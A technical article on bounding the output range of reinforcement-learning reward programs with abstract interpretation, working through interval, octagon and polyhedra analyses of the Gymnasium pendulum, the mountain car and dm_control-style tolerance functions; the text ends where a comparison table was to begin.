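# Bounding the output range of numerical reward code with abstract interpretation: intervals, octagons and polyhedra

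## What it means to bound the output of a reward program

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (such as a simulated robot's joint angles, speeds and contact forces), picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The reward program is the code that computes the reward at each step from the state, the action and any stored variables. It is ordinary code, usually some short arithmetic that an engineer wrote.

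Bounding a reward program's output means finding a lower and an upper limit that no run of the code can cross. Abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, can compute such limits from the source code without running it. The limits hold for a given input box, which is an assumed lower and upper limit for each input. The true range is the smallest interval containing every value the code can return on that box, and a sound bound is any computed range that contains the true range. Sampling can underestimate the true range, because the lowest and highest rewards seen in a million simulated steps lie inside it and a rarer input may still produce a value beyond them.

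### Reasons to want a bound

An agent's return is its total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor g between 0 and 1 at each step: r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ and so on. If every reward lies in [m, M], the geometric series 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) puts the return in [m/(1 − g), M/(1 − g)]. With g = 0.99 and rewards in [0, 1], no return exceeds 100, so a network that predicts a return of 140 is wrong. The formula assumes that the task never ends. An episode that stops early has the same return as one that continues with zero rewards, so the bounds must then use min(m, 0) in place of m and max(M, 0) in place of M. For example, with g = 0.99 and rewards in [1, 2], an endless episode returns at least 100, but a one-step episode may return only 1.

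A bound can also be used to check documentation. Programmers write a reward's intended range in a comment, then edit the code without updating the comment. If the computed range lies inside the documented one, the comment is right for every input in the box. If the computed range extends beyond the documented one, either the comment is wrong or the bound is loose, and someone has to check which.

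Perhaps the most practical use is to bound each term of a reward separately. Suppose a walking reward adds the forward speed, between 0 and 3 metres per second, and subtracts 0.01 times the square of a motor torque between −40 and 40. The first term lies in [0, 3] and the second in [−16, 0]. The penalty can far outweigh the reward for speed, so an agent may well learn to stand still. With the bounds, a designer can see this in a minute rather than after possibly days of training. A small sound bound proves that a term cannot dominate, but a large one shows only that it might, because the computed range may be wider than the true one.

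### Running a program on intervals

A three-line program can introduce the analysis. Its input `dist` is a robot's distance from a target in metres, with an input box of 0 to 4. The reward is a bonus that shrinks to zero at two metres, minus the distance.

```
bonus = 2 - dist
if bonus < 0: bonus = 0
return bonus - dist
```

A program state assigns one number to each variable at one point in the code. The set of reachable states at that point contains every state that some input in the box produces there. After the first line, this set is the line segment of all pairs with `dist` between 0 and 4 and `bonus` equal to 2 − `dist`. Computing with such sets directly is undecidable if the variables have infinite range. If the range is finite but realistically large, it is extremely computationally intensive at best, as Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine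 Learning*.

An abstract domain replaces arbitrary sets of states with a family of sets that are easy to write down, and gives rules for computing on them. In the interval domain, an abstract state is one interval per variable. Its meaning, written γ, is the set of states whose values fall inside those intervals. For `dist` in [0, 4] and `bonus` in [−2, 2], this set is a square, and the reachable segment is one of its diagonals. Every other point of the square is spurious, meaning that the abstract state includes it but no input produces it.

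Each operation in the program has a transfer function, the rule for its effect on an abstract state. For subtraction, the rule is [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], so the first line gives `bonus` the interval 2 − [0, 4] = [−2, 2].

The `if` needs two further operations, a guard and a join. A guard narrows an abstract state using a branch's condition. For the condition x ≤ y, with x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], *Constraint-based reachability* (Gotlieb, Denmat and Lazaar, 2013) gives the rule that x shrinks to [a, min(b, d)] and y to [max(a, c), d]. Comparing `bonus` with zero therefore leaves [−2, 0] where the condition holds and [0, 2] where it fails. (The rule treats < as ≤ because a closed interval includes its end points.) The first branch then sets `bonus` to 0. A join merges the abstract states of the two branches into one that covers both. For intervals, this is the smallest interval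 containing both, so [0, 0] and [0, 2] become [0, 2]. The last line gives [0, 2] − [0, 4] = [−4, 2].

This also happens to be the true range, since the program returns 2 at a distance of 0 and −4 at a distance of 4. Soundness is a weaker property, which holds even when the computed range is wider than the true one. Let f be the effect of an operation on real sets of states and f♯ its transfer function. Gotlieb and colleagues define f♯ as sound if f(γ(y)) ⊆ γ(f♯(y)) for every abstract state y. In other words, the new abstract state describes every result of running the operation on the states that y describes. If each step is sound, so is the whole chain, because each step starts from a set that already covers every reachable state.

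### Tight, loose and infinite

Small changes to the last line can spoil the result. For example, a typo could turn the minus into a plus, or the programmer could then take the reciprocal. The ranges below were calculated by hand for `dist` in [0, 4].

| Last line | True range | Range from intervals | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return bonus - dist` | [−4, 2] | [−4, 2] | 1 |
| `return bonus + dist` | [2, 4] | [0, 6] | 3 |
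| `return 1 / (bonus + dist)` | [1/4, 1/2] | [1/6, ∞) | infinite |

With the plus sign, the true sum is 2 for distances up to two metres and equals the distance beyond that. The interval state doesn't record how the two variables are related, so the analysis has to allow for a distance of 4 and a bonus of 2 at once, which no input produces. The resulting bound is sound but loose. The next division then produces an infinite bound, because the computed interval for the divisor includes zero, although its true range does not.

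The last column gives the width of the computed range divided by the width of the true range, and all the cases that follow use this ratio. For a sound bound, it is at least 1. A bound is tight if the ratio is 1 or close to it, sound but loose if the ratio is larger and finite, and infinite if at least one end is infinite. An infinite bound can still be useful, since the lower limit of 1/6 in the table is correct. The end points should be given with the ratio because it doesn't show which end is loose, and only the upper end matters to someone worried about an exploitable bonus.

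Losses of this kind can also build up along a computation. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, runs intervals through a small neural network, which she treats as a program of weighted sums and `if` statements. Many reward programs have a similar structure. From two inputs in [0, 1], the network computes one value in [4, 6] and another in [3, 4], and both ranges are exact. The analysis gives [0, 3] for their difference, but the true range is [1, 2] because both values rise with the same inputs, so the width ratio is 3. A later value that depends on this difference gets [−4, 4] when its true range is [−1, 1], a ratio of 4. The analysis ends in a false alarm because it fails to prove a property that the network has.

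### Why exact ranges are out of reach

No method can always return the true range of a program with loops. Rice (1953) proved the basic result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, where the sets are the ranges of computable functions. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, such as containing no number above 10, no general method can decide from a program whether its range has that property. Rice showed that this holds even when every function always returns a value, so the result does not depend on programs that never finish. It also holds for the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute using only loops with a repeat count fixed in advance.

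The functions in Rice's theorem accept every non-negative integer, but a reward program on a real computer has finitely many possible combinations of inputs. If the program always terminates, one could in principle run it on all of them. With eight 32-bit inputs, however, there are 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷, which is too many to run.

Even without loops, the general case is still hard. A. A. Gaganov proved in 1981 that computing the range of a polynomial over a box is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every polynomial unless P = NP. *A bright side of NP-hardness of interval computations* (Traylor and Kreinovich, 1995) gives a slightly modified version of the proof. It starts from a logic problem already known to be NP-hard, which is to find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list of clauses such as "v₁ or not v₂ or v₃".

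The proof turns each logical variable into a number x between 0 and 1, with 0 standing for true. A negation becomes 1 − x, a clause becomes the product of its parts, and the whole formula becomes the sum of the products. No product is ever negative, and when every x is 0 or 1, a product is zero exactly when some part of its clause is true. The sum therefore reaches zero if and only if some choice of truth values satisfies the formula, so finding the lower end of the range solves the logic problem. In the proof's small example, "v₁ or v₂" together with "v₁ or not v₂" becomes x₁x₂ + x₁(1 − x₂), which simplifies to x₁ and has true range [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic on the unsimplified form gives [0, 2] (worked by hand).

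In *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard*, Kreinovich and Kosheleva proved that, for any k > 1, it is also NP-hard to compute an enclosure at most k times as wide as the true range. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a width ratio of 2, or even 1,000, on all polynomials. Their proof needs polynomials of high degree. Computing exact ranges is NP-hard even for quadratics, but they leave open whether approximating those ranges is too.

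I think this is probably less worrying for someone with an actual reward program than it may seem, since these are worst cases as the number of variables grows.

*Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017) gives a theorem that, for any fixed number of variables, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the end points of a polynomial's range to any chosen accuracy. *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009) also attributes the hardness to the growing number of variables. A reward for a pendulum has three inputs, while one for a walking robot may have dozens. Many rewards are also sums of terms that depend on separate inputs, so the range of the whole reward is the sum of the terms' ranges.

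According to Urban and Miné, an analysis tool must give up full automation, generality (so it handles only some programs) or completeness (so it sometimes rejects a correct program). Abstract interpretation keeps the first two but can raise false alarms.

### Three domains and an input box

The number of false alarms depends largely on the choice of domain. Intervals use constraints of the form a ≤ x ≤ b, with one pair of limits for each variable. Octagons add constraints on pairs of variables, of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. In the program above, these are enough to express that `bonus + dist` is at least 2, which recovers the true range [2, 4]. Polyhedra allow any linear inequality, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c, over any number of variables, but require much more computation.

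Intervals came first, and Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, traces them to an idea that Radhia Cousot had at a summer school in 1973. The analysis of loops did not terminate until the Cousots introduced widening, which pushes unstable bounds to infinity. They published the interval analysis in 1976, in *Static Determination of Dynamic Properties of Programs*, and set out the general theory in their 1977 paper *Abstract Interpretation*.

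In any abstract domain, a range means little without its input box. For the version of the program with the plus sign, intervals return the exact range, [3, 4], when `dist` lies in [3, 4]. When `dist` lies in [0, 2], they return [0, 4], although the program always returns 2. The true range then has zero width, so the ratio is undefined. The box is also an assumption about the simulator, and if a value falls outside it, the bound is no longer guaranteed. A box usually includes combinations of values that a robot never reaches, such as every joint at its limit and moving at top speed, so even a tight bound can be wider than the range of rewards an agent will earn.

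There seems to be no published comparison of intervals, octagons and polyhedra on reward code, so most of the ranges in the cases below come from applying the rules by hand to the source code of real rewards. These ranges are labelled "worked by hand". They assume exact real arithmetic and ignore floating-point rounding, which can shift an end point slightly.

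## The pendulum reward: when intervals give the exact range

The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a Python library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. One of the simplest tasks is a pendulum that starts at a random angle. One end is attached to a fixed point, and the agent applies a torque (a turning force) to the free end, trying to swing the pendulum upright and hold it there. The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* page gives the reward at each step as

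reward = −(angle² + 0.1 · speed² + 0.001 · torque²)

The angle is measured in radians from upright and lies in [−π, π]. The speed lies in [−8, 8] and the torque in [−2, 2]. The page also gives a reward range of [−16.2736044, 0] for comparison.

### The rules of interval arithmetic

The interval domain takes its transfer functions from interval arithmetic, as Gotlieb and colleagues point out. For x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], the rules are:

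| Operation | Resulting interval |
|---|---|
| x + y | [a + c, b + d] |
| x − y | [a − d, b − c] |
| x · y | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |
| x / y | x · [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain 0 |
| xⁿ, n even | [aⁿ, bⁿ] if a ≥ 0; [bⁿ, aⁿ] if b ≤ 0; otherwise [0, max(aⁿ, bⁿ)] |
| min(x, y) | [min(a, c), min(b, d)] |
| max(x, y) | [max(a, c), max(b, d)] |
| clip(x, l, h) | [clip(a, l, h), clip(b, l, h)] |

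*Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*, by Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta, lists all of these rules except the one for clipping. Clipping raises values below l to l and lowers values above h to h. It is the same as min(max(x, l), h), so its rule follows from the rules for min and max. Multiplication has four candidates because a larger y makes the product smaller when x is negative. Even powers have their own rule because x² is smallest at 0, which may lie inside the interval.

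Applied to the pendulum, the rules give the following (worked by hand):

| Step | Interval |
|---|---|
| angle² | [0, 9.8696044] |
| 0.1 · speed² | 0.1 · [0, 64] = [0, 6.4] |
| 0.001 · torque² | 0.001 · [0, 4] = [0, 0.004] |
| sum | [0, 16.2736044] |
| reward | [−16.2736044, 0] |

This is both the documented range and the true one. A motionless upright pendulum with no torque earns 0, and a pendulum that passes the lowest point at speed 8 under full torque earns the minimum. The intermediate lines also show that the torque penalty never exceeds 0.004 while the angle penalty can reach 9.87, so the reward barely discourages an agent from using full torque all the time.

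A computer stores π, 0.1 and most other real numbers only approximately, so an analyser must round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Otherwise, a reachable reward may fall just outside the computed range. The documented minimum of −16.2736044 is slightly too high because it was rounded up from −(π² + 6.404), which is about −16.27360440109.

### Why the result is exact

The pendulum result is an instance of a theorem that Walster (2001), in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*, credits to Ramon Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. In the version given in *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020), interval evaluation in exact real arithmetic returns the exact range if the function is continuous on the input box and each variable occurs at most once in the expression.

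Each rule in the table is exact as long as x and y can take every combination of values in their intervals. If no variable occurs twice, the two sides of any operation share no variables, so the value of one side doesn't restrict the other. Continuity means that each side takes every value between its two ends. Each operation therefore starts from exact ranges and returns an exact range, up to the final result. In the pendulum reward, the angle, speed and torque each occur once, and squaring is a single continuous operation with an exact rule.

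Without the continuity condition, the bound can be loose even when the variable occurs only once. *Hybridization of interval methods* illustrates this with 1/x², computed as the square of 1/x. For x in [−1, 1] excluding 0, the true range is [1, ∞), because 1/x never falls strictly between −1 and 1. An interval cannot exclude that gap, so the analysis gets (−∞, ∞) for 1/x and [0, ∞) for its square. Walster adds that the theorem can also fail when the intervals have infinite end points, and attributes this to division.

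### The same reward with x*x

Suppose a programmer writes `angle * angle` in place of the square, and does the same for the speed and the torque. The program behaves the same, but an analyser that applies the product rule now computes [−π, π] · [−π, π] = [−π², π²], because the rule allows the first factor to be π while the second is −π. The ranges for the squared speed and torque become [−64, 64] and [−4, 4], so the reward's range becomes [−16.27, 16.27] (worked by hand).

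The computed interval is only twice as wide as the exact range, but all the excess is at the upper end. With a discount factor of 0.99, this raises the upper bound on the return from 0 to about 1,627, so a check against the bound would miss a network that predicts positive returns below that value, even though the task has none.

This is the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of one variable as if they were independent. For squares, the simplest fix is the rule for even powers. It applies directly to Python code that uses `** 2`, such as the port of the task in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.custom.pendulum*. In a language without a power operator, the analyser has to detect that both factors are the same variable.

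Kosheleva and colleagues cite a proof that, without a rule for squares, no rewriting of x² in the usual arithmetic operations gives its exact range on every interval. If an analyser lacks that rule, a programmer can still get the exact range by writing `max(0, x*x)`. The product rule already gives the correct upper end, and its lower end is wrong only when the interval contains both negative and positive numbers, in which case the correct value is 0.

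### Rewriting an expression

Rewriting often does help with other expressions. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) uses the example 2x − x with x in [0, 1]. Intervals give [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], so an analyser can't prove that the result is never negative. Simplifying the expression to x gives [0, 1], which proves it immediately. The paper also states a general law for factoring: the interval for x · (y + z) always lies inside the interval for x · y + x · z.

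Factoring can nevertheless make a bound worse. Imagine that an engineer changes the pendulum's target from upright to an angle of 1 radian, so that the angle penalty becomes (angle − 1)². There are several ways to write it, and their ranges for an angle in [−π, π] differ (worked by hand, to two decimal places):

| Expression | Range from intervals | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|
| angle² − 2 · angle + 1 | [−5.28, 17.15] | 1.31 |
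| angle · (angle − 2) + 1 | [−15.15, 17.15] | 1.88 |
| (angle − 1)² | [0, 17.15] | 1 |

The middle row is the nested, or Horner, form of the polynomial. According to *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026), this form often gives tighter ranges because it reduces the dependency problem. Here it gives a wider range, because factoring breaks up the square and the special rule for squares no longer applies. This doesn't violate the factoring law, which applies when the expanded form computes angle² by the product rule. That expanded form also gives [−15.15, 17.15].

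The last row is exact because the angle occurs once. Kosheleva and colleagues' general method is to complete the square, which turns any quadratic ax² + bx + c into a(x − p)² + q, with p = −b/(2a) and q = c − b²/(4a). They also rewrite the fraction x/(x + y) as 1/(1 + y/x). If x and y are the forces on a robot's left and right foot, both in [1, 2], then interval arithmetic bounds the left foot's share by [1/4, 1] using the original expression and by the true range, [1/3, 2/3], using the rewritten one (worked by hand). The rewritten form divides by zero when x is 0, so it is safer to rewrite a copy for the analysis than to edit the reward.

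If no single-use form can be found, checking for monotonicity may help. When an expression only rises, or only falls, as a variable increases across its interval, the extremes lie at that variable's end points, and its repeated occurrences don't loosen the bounds. *Hybridization of interval methods* describes this as the most powerful remedy. Splitting the input box into smaller pieces also tightens the result but requires more runs.

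For some polynomials, no rewriting makes interval arithmetic give the exact range. The main result of Kosheleva and colleagues is that x³ − x · y is among the simplest of these. With x in [0, 1] and y fixed between 1 and 3, its minimum is −(2/3) · y · √(y/3). Interval rules compute end points from the input limits using arithmetic and comparisons, and no finite combination of those operations produces a square root for every y. Polynomials of degree two, like the pendulum reward, never have this obstacle. But when they wrote, it was still an open question how to find a form that gives the exact range, or how to tell whether one exists.

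### Where the input limits come from

The calculation so far has taken the three input limits for granted. In the PyTorch port, the relevant lines come to this, with shorter names:

```
u = clip(u, -max_torque, max_torque)
angle = ((th + pi) % (2 * pi)) - pi
cost = angle**2 + 0.1 * thdot**2 + 0.001 * u**2
```

The simulator stores the raw angle `th` and never resets it after a full turn. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so at speed 8 the angle can change by 0.4 radians per step, or 80 radians over a 200-step episode. Without the second line, the best bound on the squared angle from these figures would be about 6,900.

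The modulo operation `%` wraps the angle to within one full turn. If the interval for `th + pi` lies inside a single turn, the transfer function subtracts the right number of full turns from both ends. Otherwise it returns [0, 2π], and subtracting π gives [−π, π]. This case applies to a pendulum that may have turned many times, and the interval is exact because the wrapped angle can take any value in it.

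The same rule is loose for a narrow interval across the jump. If `th` lies in [3, 3.5], the pendulum is near the bottom, and its wrapped angle is either between 3 and π or between −π and −2.78. The true range of the squared angle is [7.74, 9.87], but the analysis returns [0, 9.87], which is more than 4 times as wide (worked by hand). Although `th` occurs only once, Moore's theorem doesn't apply, because the modulo operation is discontinuous.

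Porting the code to another language can also change the output range. Python's `%` never returns a negative number when the divisor is positive, but C's `fmod` keeps the sign of its first argument. A literal translation to C could therefore return angles down to −3π and penalties up to 9π², or about 88.8.

The reward does not clip the stored speed `thdot`, but the simulator clips each new speed to [−8, 8] before storing it. By default, the starting speed lies in [−1, 1], so the stored speed always stays within [−8, 8]. However, a user can change the starting limits, and a comment in an adapted copy of the source, credited to Luis, warns that this may put the state out of bounds. In that copy, a starting speed limit of 20 allows a first reward of −(π² + 40 + 0.004), or about −49.87, which is about three times the documented minimum.

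The torque is the only input that the agent controls directly, and the first line clips it before it enters the cost. With `max_torque` at its default of 2, an action of 60 adds 0.004 to the cost, the same as an action of 2. The bound on the reward therefore holds for every action the agent could send. PyTorch's port declares the reward as unbounded, which is valid because the port also accepts the torque and speed limits as parameters and doesn't bound them. For the default values, an analyser could fill in [−16.2736044, 0].

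If the code squared the torque before clipping it, the reward would have no lower limit. This happens in PyTorchRL, a separate library with its own pendulum reward. An older version, now commented out, clipped the action to [−2, 2], but the active line squares the action without clipping it first.

### The mountain car and the raw action

Another Gymnasium task, MountainCarContinuous, has the same weakness. A car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb the hill on one side. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* page, the force on the car is the action clipped to [−1, 1], and the reward is −0.1 · action² at each step, plus 100 on reaching the goal. A reader could easily conclude that the reward never falls below −0.1.

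The code of several ports suggests the opposite. *Merge pull request #95 from salesforce/mountain-car-cont* (Emerald01, 2024), a port written for fast training on graphics processors, stores the clipped action in a new variable, `force`, and uses it to move the car, but the penalty squares the original variable, `action`. The port includes a test that checks its consistency with the original class in Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor. Google's version, *Source code for deluca.envs.classic._mountain_car* (Sigaud, 2020), keeps the older reward lines as comments, which also square the raw action.

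Interval analysis handles the goal bonus with a join. The bonus is 0 in one branch and 100 in the other, so it gets [0, 100], and subtracting the penalty gives these ranges (worked by hand):

| Actions the agent may send | Penalty on the raw action | Penalty on the clipped force |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−0.1, 100] | [−0.1, 100] |
| [−3, 3] | [−0.9, 100] | [−0.1, 100] |
| [−60, 60] | [−360, 100] | [−0.1, 100] |
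| any real number | (−∞, 100] | [−0.1, 100] |

Every range in the table is exact. The infinite bound in the last row is correct because the reward has no minimum, so a more precise domain would not improve it.

Actions of 60 are plausible. In a forum thread, *ARS produces actions outside of `action_space` bounds*, a user of the Ray library reported that 80 to 90 per cent of a learning algorithm's actions fell outside the intended range of −3 to 3, some as high as 60 or more. This is one person's report of what may have been a bug, but in the mountain car a single action of 60 would incur a penalty of 360, more than three times the bonus for reaching the goal.

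Penalising the raw action may be sensible, since it gives the agent a reason to return to the permitted range, whereas a penalty on the clipped force is constant beyond the limits. But any declared bound then depends on which actions the caller passes. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous* page describes a variant that reports time and fuel as separate rewards, and declares a range of [−1, 0] for the fuel reward, which is minus the action squared. That range is exact for actions in [−1, 1], but an action of 3 would give −9 unless something clips it first.

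Clipping the final total would restore a lower limit but would also hide differences between bad actions. Gymnasium's optional `ClipAction` wrapper, described on the Farama Foundation's *Action Wrappers* page, instead clips each action to the permitted range before the task's own code runs. The program then guarantees that the input lies in [−1, 1], so the mountain car's reward stays in [−0.1, 100] whatever the agent sends.

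## Rewards for staying inside a target range: branches and piecewise functions

Unlike the pendulum reward, many robot rewards have branches, because they give the full reward while some quantity, such as the height of a walking robot's torso, stays inside a target range, and less outside it. DeepMind's dm_control, a collection of Python libraries and simulated control tasks, provides the function `tolerance` for this. As described in *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020), `tolerance` returns 1 inside the target range. Outside, the output falls with distance from the range and reaches a chosen value, `value_at_margin`, at a distance called the margin. All outputs lie in [0, 1], so averages and products of them do too, and the return from a standard episode of 1,000 steps lies in [0, 1000].

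The robot simulation library ManiSkill has an adapted version, which appears in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*. Its documentation also gives an output of 1 inside the target and between 0 and 1 outside. The user can choose between several shapes for the fall-off. With shorter names, the linear one comes to this:

```
inside = (lower <= x) and (x <= upper)
d = where(x < lower, lower - x, x - upper) / margin
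fall = where(abs(d * scale) < 1, 1 - d * scale, 0)
value = where(inside, 1, fall)
```

Here `scale` is 1 minus the value at the margin. The function `where(c, a, b)` works on whole arrays, such as the positions of thousands of simulated robots. Both `a` and `b` are computed for every element before `where` picks `a` where the condition holds and `b` elsewhere. The simplest transfer function therefore joins the full ranges of `a` and `b`. A more precise one treats each element like an ordinary `if` and applies guards to `a` and `b` before joining them. This is sound because the value that `where` doesn't pick has no effect on the result.

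Suppose that the target is [−1, 1], the margin is 1, the value at the margin is 0 and `x` lies in [−2, 2]. The two transfer functions give these ranges (worked by hand):

| Variable | Plain join | Guards, then join | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| `d` | [−3, 1] | [−2, 1] | [−2, 1] |
| `fall` | [0, 4] | [0, 2) | [0, 2) |
| `value` | [0, 4] | [0, 2) | [0, 1] |

With guards, the analysis is exact until the last line. Positions below −1 give a distance between 0 and 1, while all other positions give `x` − 1, which can be as low as −2. The program does compute negative distances. When `x` is 0.1, `d` is −0.9 and `fall` is 1.9. The last line then discards the 1.9 and returns 1, because 0.1 is inside the target. The analysis cannot establish that `fall` is 1.9 only when the position is inside the target, so its bound is twice as wide as the true range.

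### Why a guard on the position does not help

The last line uses `fall` only when `x` is outside the target, but this guard doesn't let the interval analysis rule out the negative distances. Outside the target, `x` is either below −1 or above 1, and the smallest interval that contains both parts is [−2, 2], the same range the analysis started with.

The problem is that the region has a gap in the middle, so it is not convex. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. *Improving Strategies via SMT Solving* (Gawlitza and Monniaux, 2018) gives an even shorter example with the same region. The program sets y to 0, tests whether x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1, and inside that branch sets y to 1 if x equals 0. The inner test can never succeed, so y is always 0. However, any analysis that describes the branch by a convex set has to include x = 0, and so also includes y = 1.

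Even a guard that did narrow `x` would leave `d` unchanged, because an interval state doesn't record that the program computed `d` from `x`. If the guard restricts `x` to values above 1, the interval for `d` is still [−2, 1]. The actual source code adds another obstacle by storing the result of the third line in `x` itself. By the last line, `x` no longer holds the position that the test refers to, so an analyser can use the test only if it has kept a copy of that position.

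Octagons can relate `x` and `d`, but the first join keeps only part of the relation. When `x` is at least −1, `d` equals `x` − 1. When `x` is below −1, `d` equals −1 − `x`, which is larger than `x` − 1. The constraint `d` ≥ `x` − 1 therefore holds in both branches, and the join keeps it. For positions above 1, it correctly implies that `d` is positive and the reward is below 1.

On the other side, the constraint `d` ≥ −1 − `x` would help. It holds for positions below −1 but fails for some positions inside the target. At `x` = −0.5, for example, `d` is −1.5, but the constraint requires at least −0.5. The octagon therefore keeps only the weaker `d` ≥ −3 − `x`, which allows a distance of −0.9 at position −1.3 and so a reward of 1.9. The true distance there is 0.3 and the true reward is 0.7. The final range, worked out by hand, is again [0, 2). Polyhedra give the same range because the smallest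 convex set containing both branches also includes the point with `x` = −1.3 and `d` = −0.9. If the programmer had tested `x > upper` first, the octagon would have recovered the lower side and lost the upper one.

### Analysing the cases separately

The remedy is partitioning, which keeps the cases of a branch apart instead of joining them. Two comparisons, `x < lower` and `x > upper`, would normally give four cases, but both cannot be true at once. Plain intervals are enough for the remaining three (worked by hand):

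| Position | `d` | `value` |
|---|---|---|
| below −1 | (0, 1] | [0, 1) |
| from −1 to 1 | [−2, 0] | 1 |
| above 1 | (0, 1] | [0, 1) |

Joining the last column gives [0, 1], the true range. In the middle row, the test in the last line always succeeds, so the analysis never uses the range of `fall`.

The analyser must split the cases before the program computes `d`. If it splits them only at the last line, each case keeps the range already computed for `d`, and the bound stays at [0, 2). Rival and Mauborgne, in *The Trace Partitioning Abstract Domain*, describe a similar difficulty in Astrée, an analyser that uses abstract interpretation to prove that C programs have no run-time errors. Their example is a function made of four straight pieces. A short loop finds the piece containing `x` and stores its number in `i`, and the next line computes the output from that piece's slope.

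For `x` in [−100, 0], the function's true range is [−1, −0.5], but intervals give [−50.5, −0.5], which is 100 times as wide. Splitting by the value of `i` after the loop doesn't help, because by then the analyser no longer records which values of `x` lead to which piece. It applies the slope of the second piece to `x` = −100, although that piece starts at −1. Splitting by the number of loop iterations gives the exact range, because each case keeps the limits that the loop's test put on `x`. This example is the closest match to `tolerance` in a deployed analyser, and intervals lose precision for the same reason in both.

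Rival and Mauborgne's method, trace partitioning, groups runs of a program by the path they took, such as which branch of an `if` they followed or how many times they repeated a loop. In a library like PyTorch, `where` is a function call, so it doesn't split runs into separate paths. An analyser for reward code would first have to translate each `where` into an `if` for a single array element.

#### The cost of many cases

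Each two-way test can double the number of cases, so k independent tests can produce up to 2ᵏ. A reward with ten `tolerance` terms, each with three cases, would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Astrée avoids this by merging cases once they are unlikely to improve the result. If the analyser merges the three cases at the end of each call to `tolerance`, it analyses only 30 cases for ten terms.

Early merging can lose precision when two terms depend on the same variable. Suppose one term returns 1 for positions in [−2, −1] and another returns 1 for positions in [1, 2], both with a margin of zero. No position is in both intervals, so the sum of the terms lies in [0, 1]. If the analyser merges the cases after each term, it gets [0, 2].

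Rival and Mauborgne measured the effect of partitioning on six embedded programs. The largest had 400,000 lines, and Astrée partitioned 2,802 of its 17,562 conditionals, along with most of its inner loops:

| Setting, for the largest program | Alarms | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|
| All partitioning on | 0 | 10 hours |
| Partitioning of conditionals off | 5,542 | 52 hours |
| All partitioning off | 7,524 | 9.5 hours |

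An alarm marks an operation that the analyser cannot prove safe. The full analysis proved the whole program safe, so all 7,524 alarms were false. The middle row also shows that a less precise analysis can be much slower. Rival and Mauborgne suggest that this is partly because the analyser has to explore branches that a tighter range would have ruled out.

These results may not carry over to a reward function of 50 lines. On the two smallest programs, with 370 and 9,500 lines, partitioning didn't change the number of alarms. But the number of alarms doesn't measure how wide the ranges are, and Rival and Mauborgne report that the ranges and other facts computed for these programs were noticeably less precise without partitioning.

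Gawlitza and Monniaux avoid listing the cases. Their method joins states only at loop heads and treats everything in between as a single block. To improve a bound, it searches for a path through the block that violates the current one. The search uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, here one with linear inequalities. A reward without loops is one block, so the method should return [0, 1] for the linear `tolerance` with a fixed target and margin. But it handles only linear arithmetic, which excludes most of the other fall-offs, and it can take exponentially many steps in the worst case.

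### The same function without branches

It may be easier to rewrite the code. The following version returns the same reward for every `x`:

```
d = max(lower - x, x - upper, 0) / margin
value = max(0, 1 - d * scale)
```

For the example above, both differences lie in [−3, 1], so `d` and `value` both lie in [0, 1] (worked by hand). The result is exact for any input box, although Moore's theorem doesn't guarantee this because `x` occurs twice. The greatest distance from the target is always at one end of the box, and the smallest is either at an end or zero.

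Published rewards use both styles. Tassa and colleagues write the reward for the cheetah, a running robot, as max(0, min(v/10, 1)), where v is its forward speed in metres per second. Moore's theorem applies, so intervals give its exact range. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020), which trains controllers for similar robots, uses `tolerance` with a linear fall-off, a target of 10 to infinity and a margin of 10. With a value of 0 at the margin, this is the same function of speed.

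For speeds in [−5, 15], intervals give [0, 1] for the version with `max` and `min`. For the other version, as coded in ManiSkill, they give [0, 2) with guards and no upper limit without them (worked by hand). The upper limit is infinite because the code subtracts the upper end of the target, which is infinity, from the speed. The linear formula then turns the resulting distance of minus infinity into a reward of plus infinity. In the real program, `where` never selects that value.

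Loose bounds also undo the main convenience of `tolerance`, which is that products of its outputs stay in [0, 1]. Multiplying two terms with computed ranges of [0, 2) gives a computed range of [0, 4), and multiplying five gives [0, 32). *Nested Mixture of Experts* multiplies the cheetah's speed term by a second `tolerance` term for its body angle. The second term has a margin of zero, so it returns either 0 or 1. Its computed range is therefore [0, 1], and the product's stays at [0, 2).

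### Smooth fall-offs

The other shapes use functions such as the exponential. If a function f is continuous and always increasing, its exact transfer function maps [a, b] to [f(a), f(b)]. If f is always decreasing instead, the result is [f(b), f(a)]. If f is also bounded, the output has finite limits even when nothing is known about the input. For example, the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is increasing and has range (−1, 1) on (−∞, ∞).

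The table compares the four shapes in ManiSkill's code, using the same target, margin and input box as before. The hand calculations apply guards but do not use partitioning.

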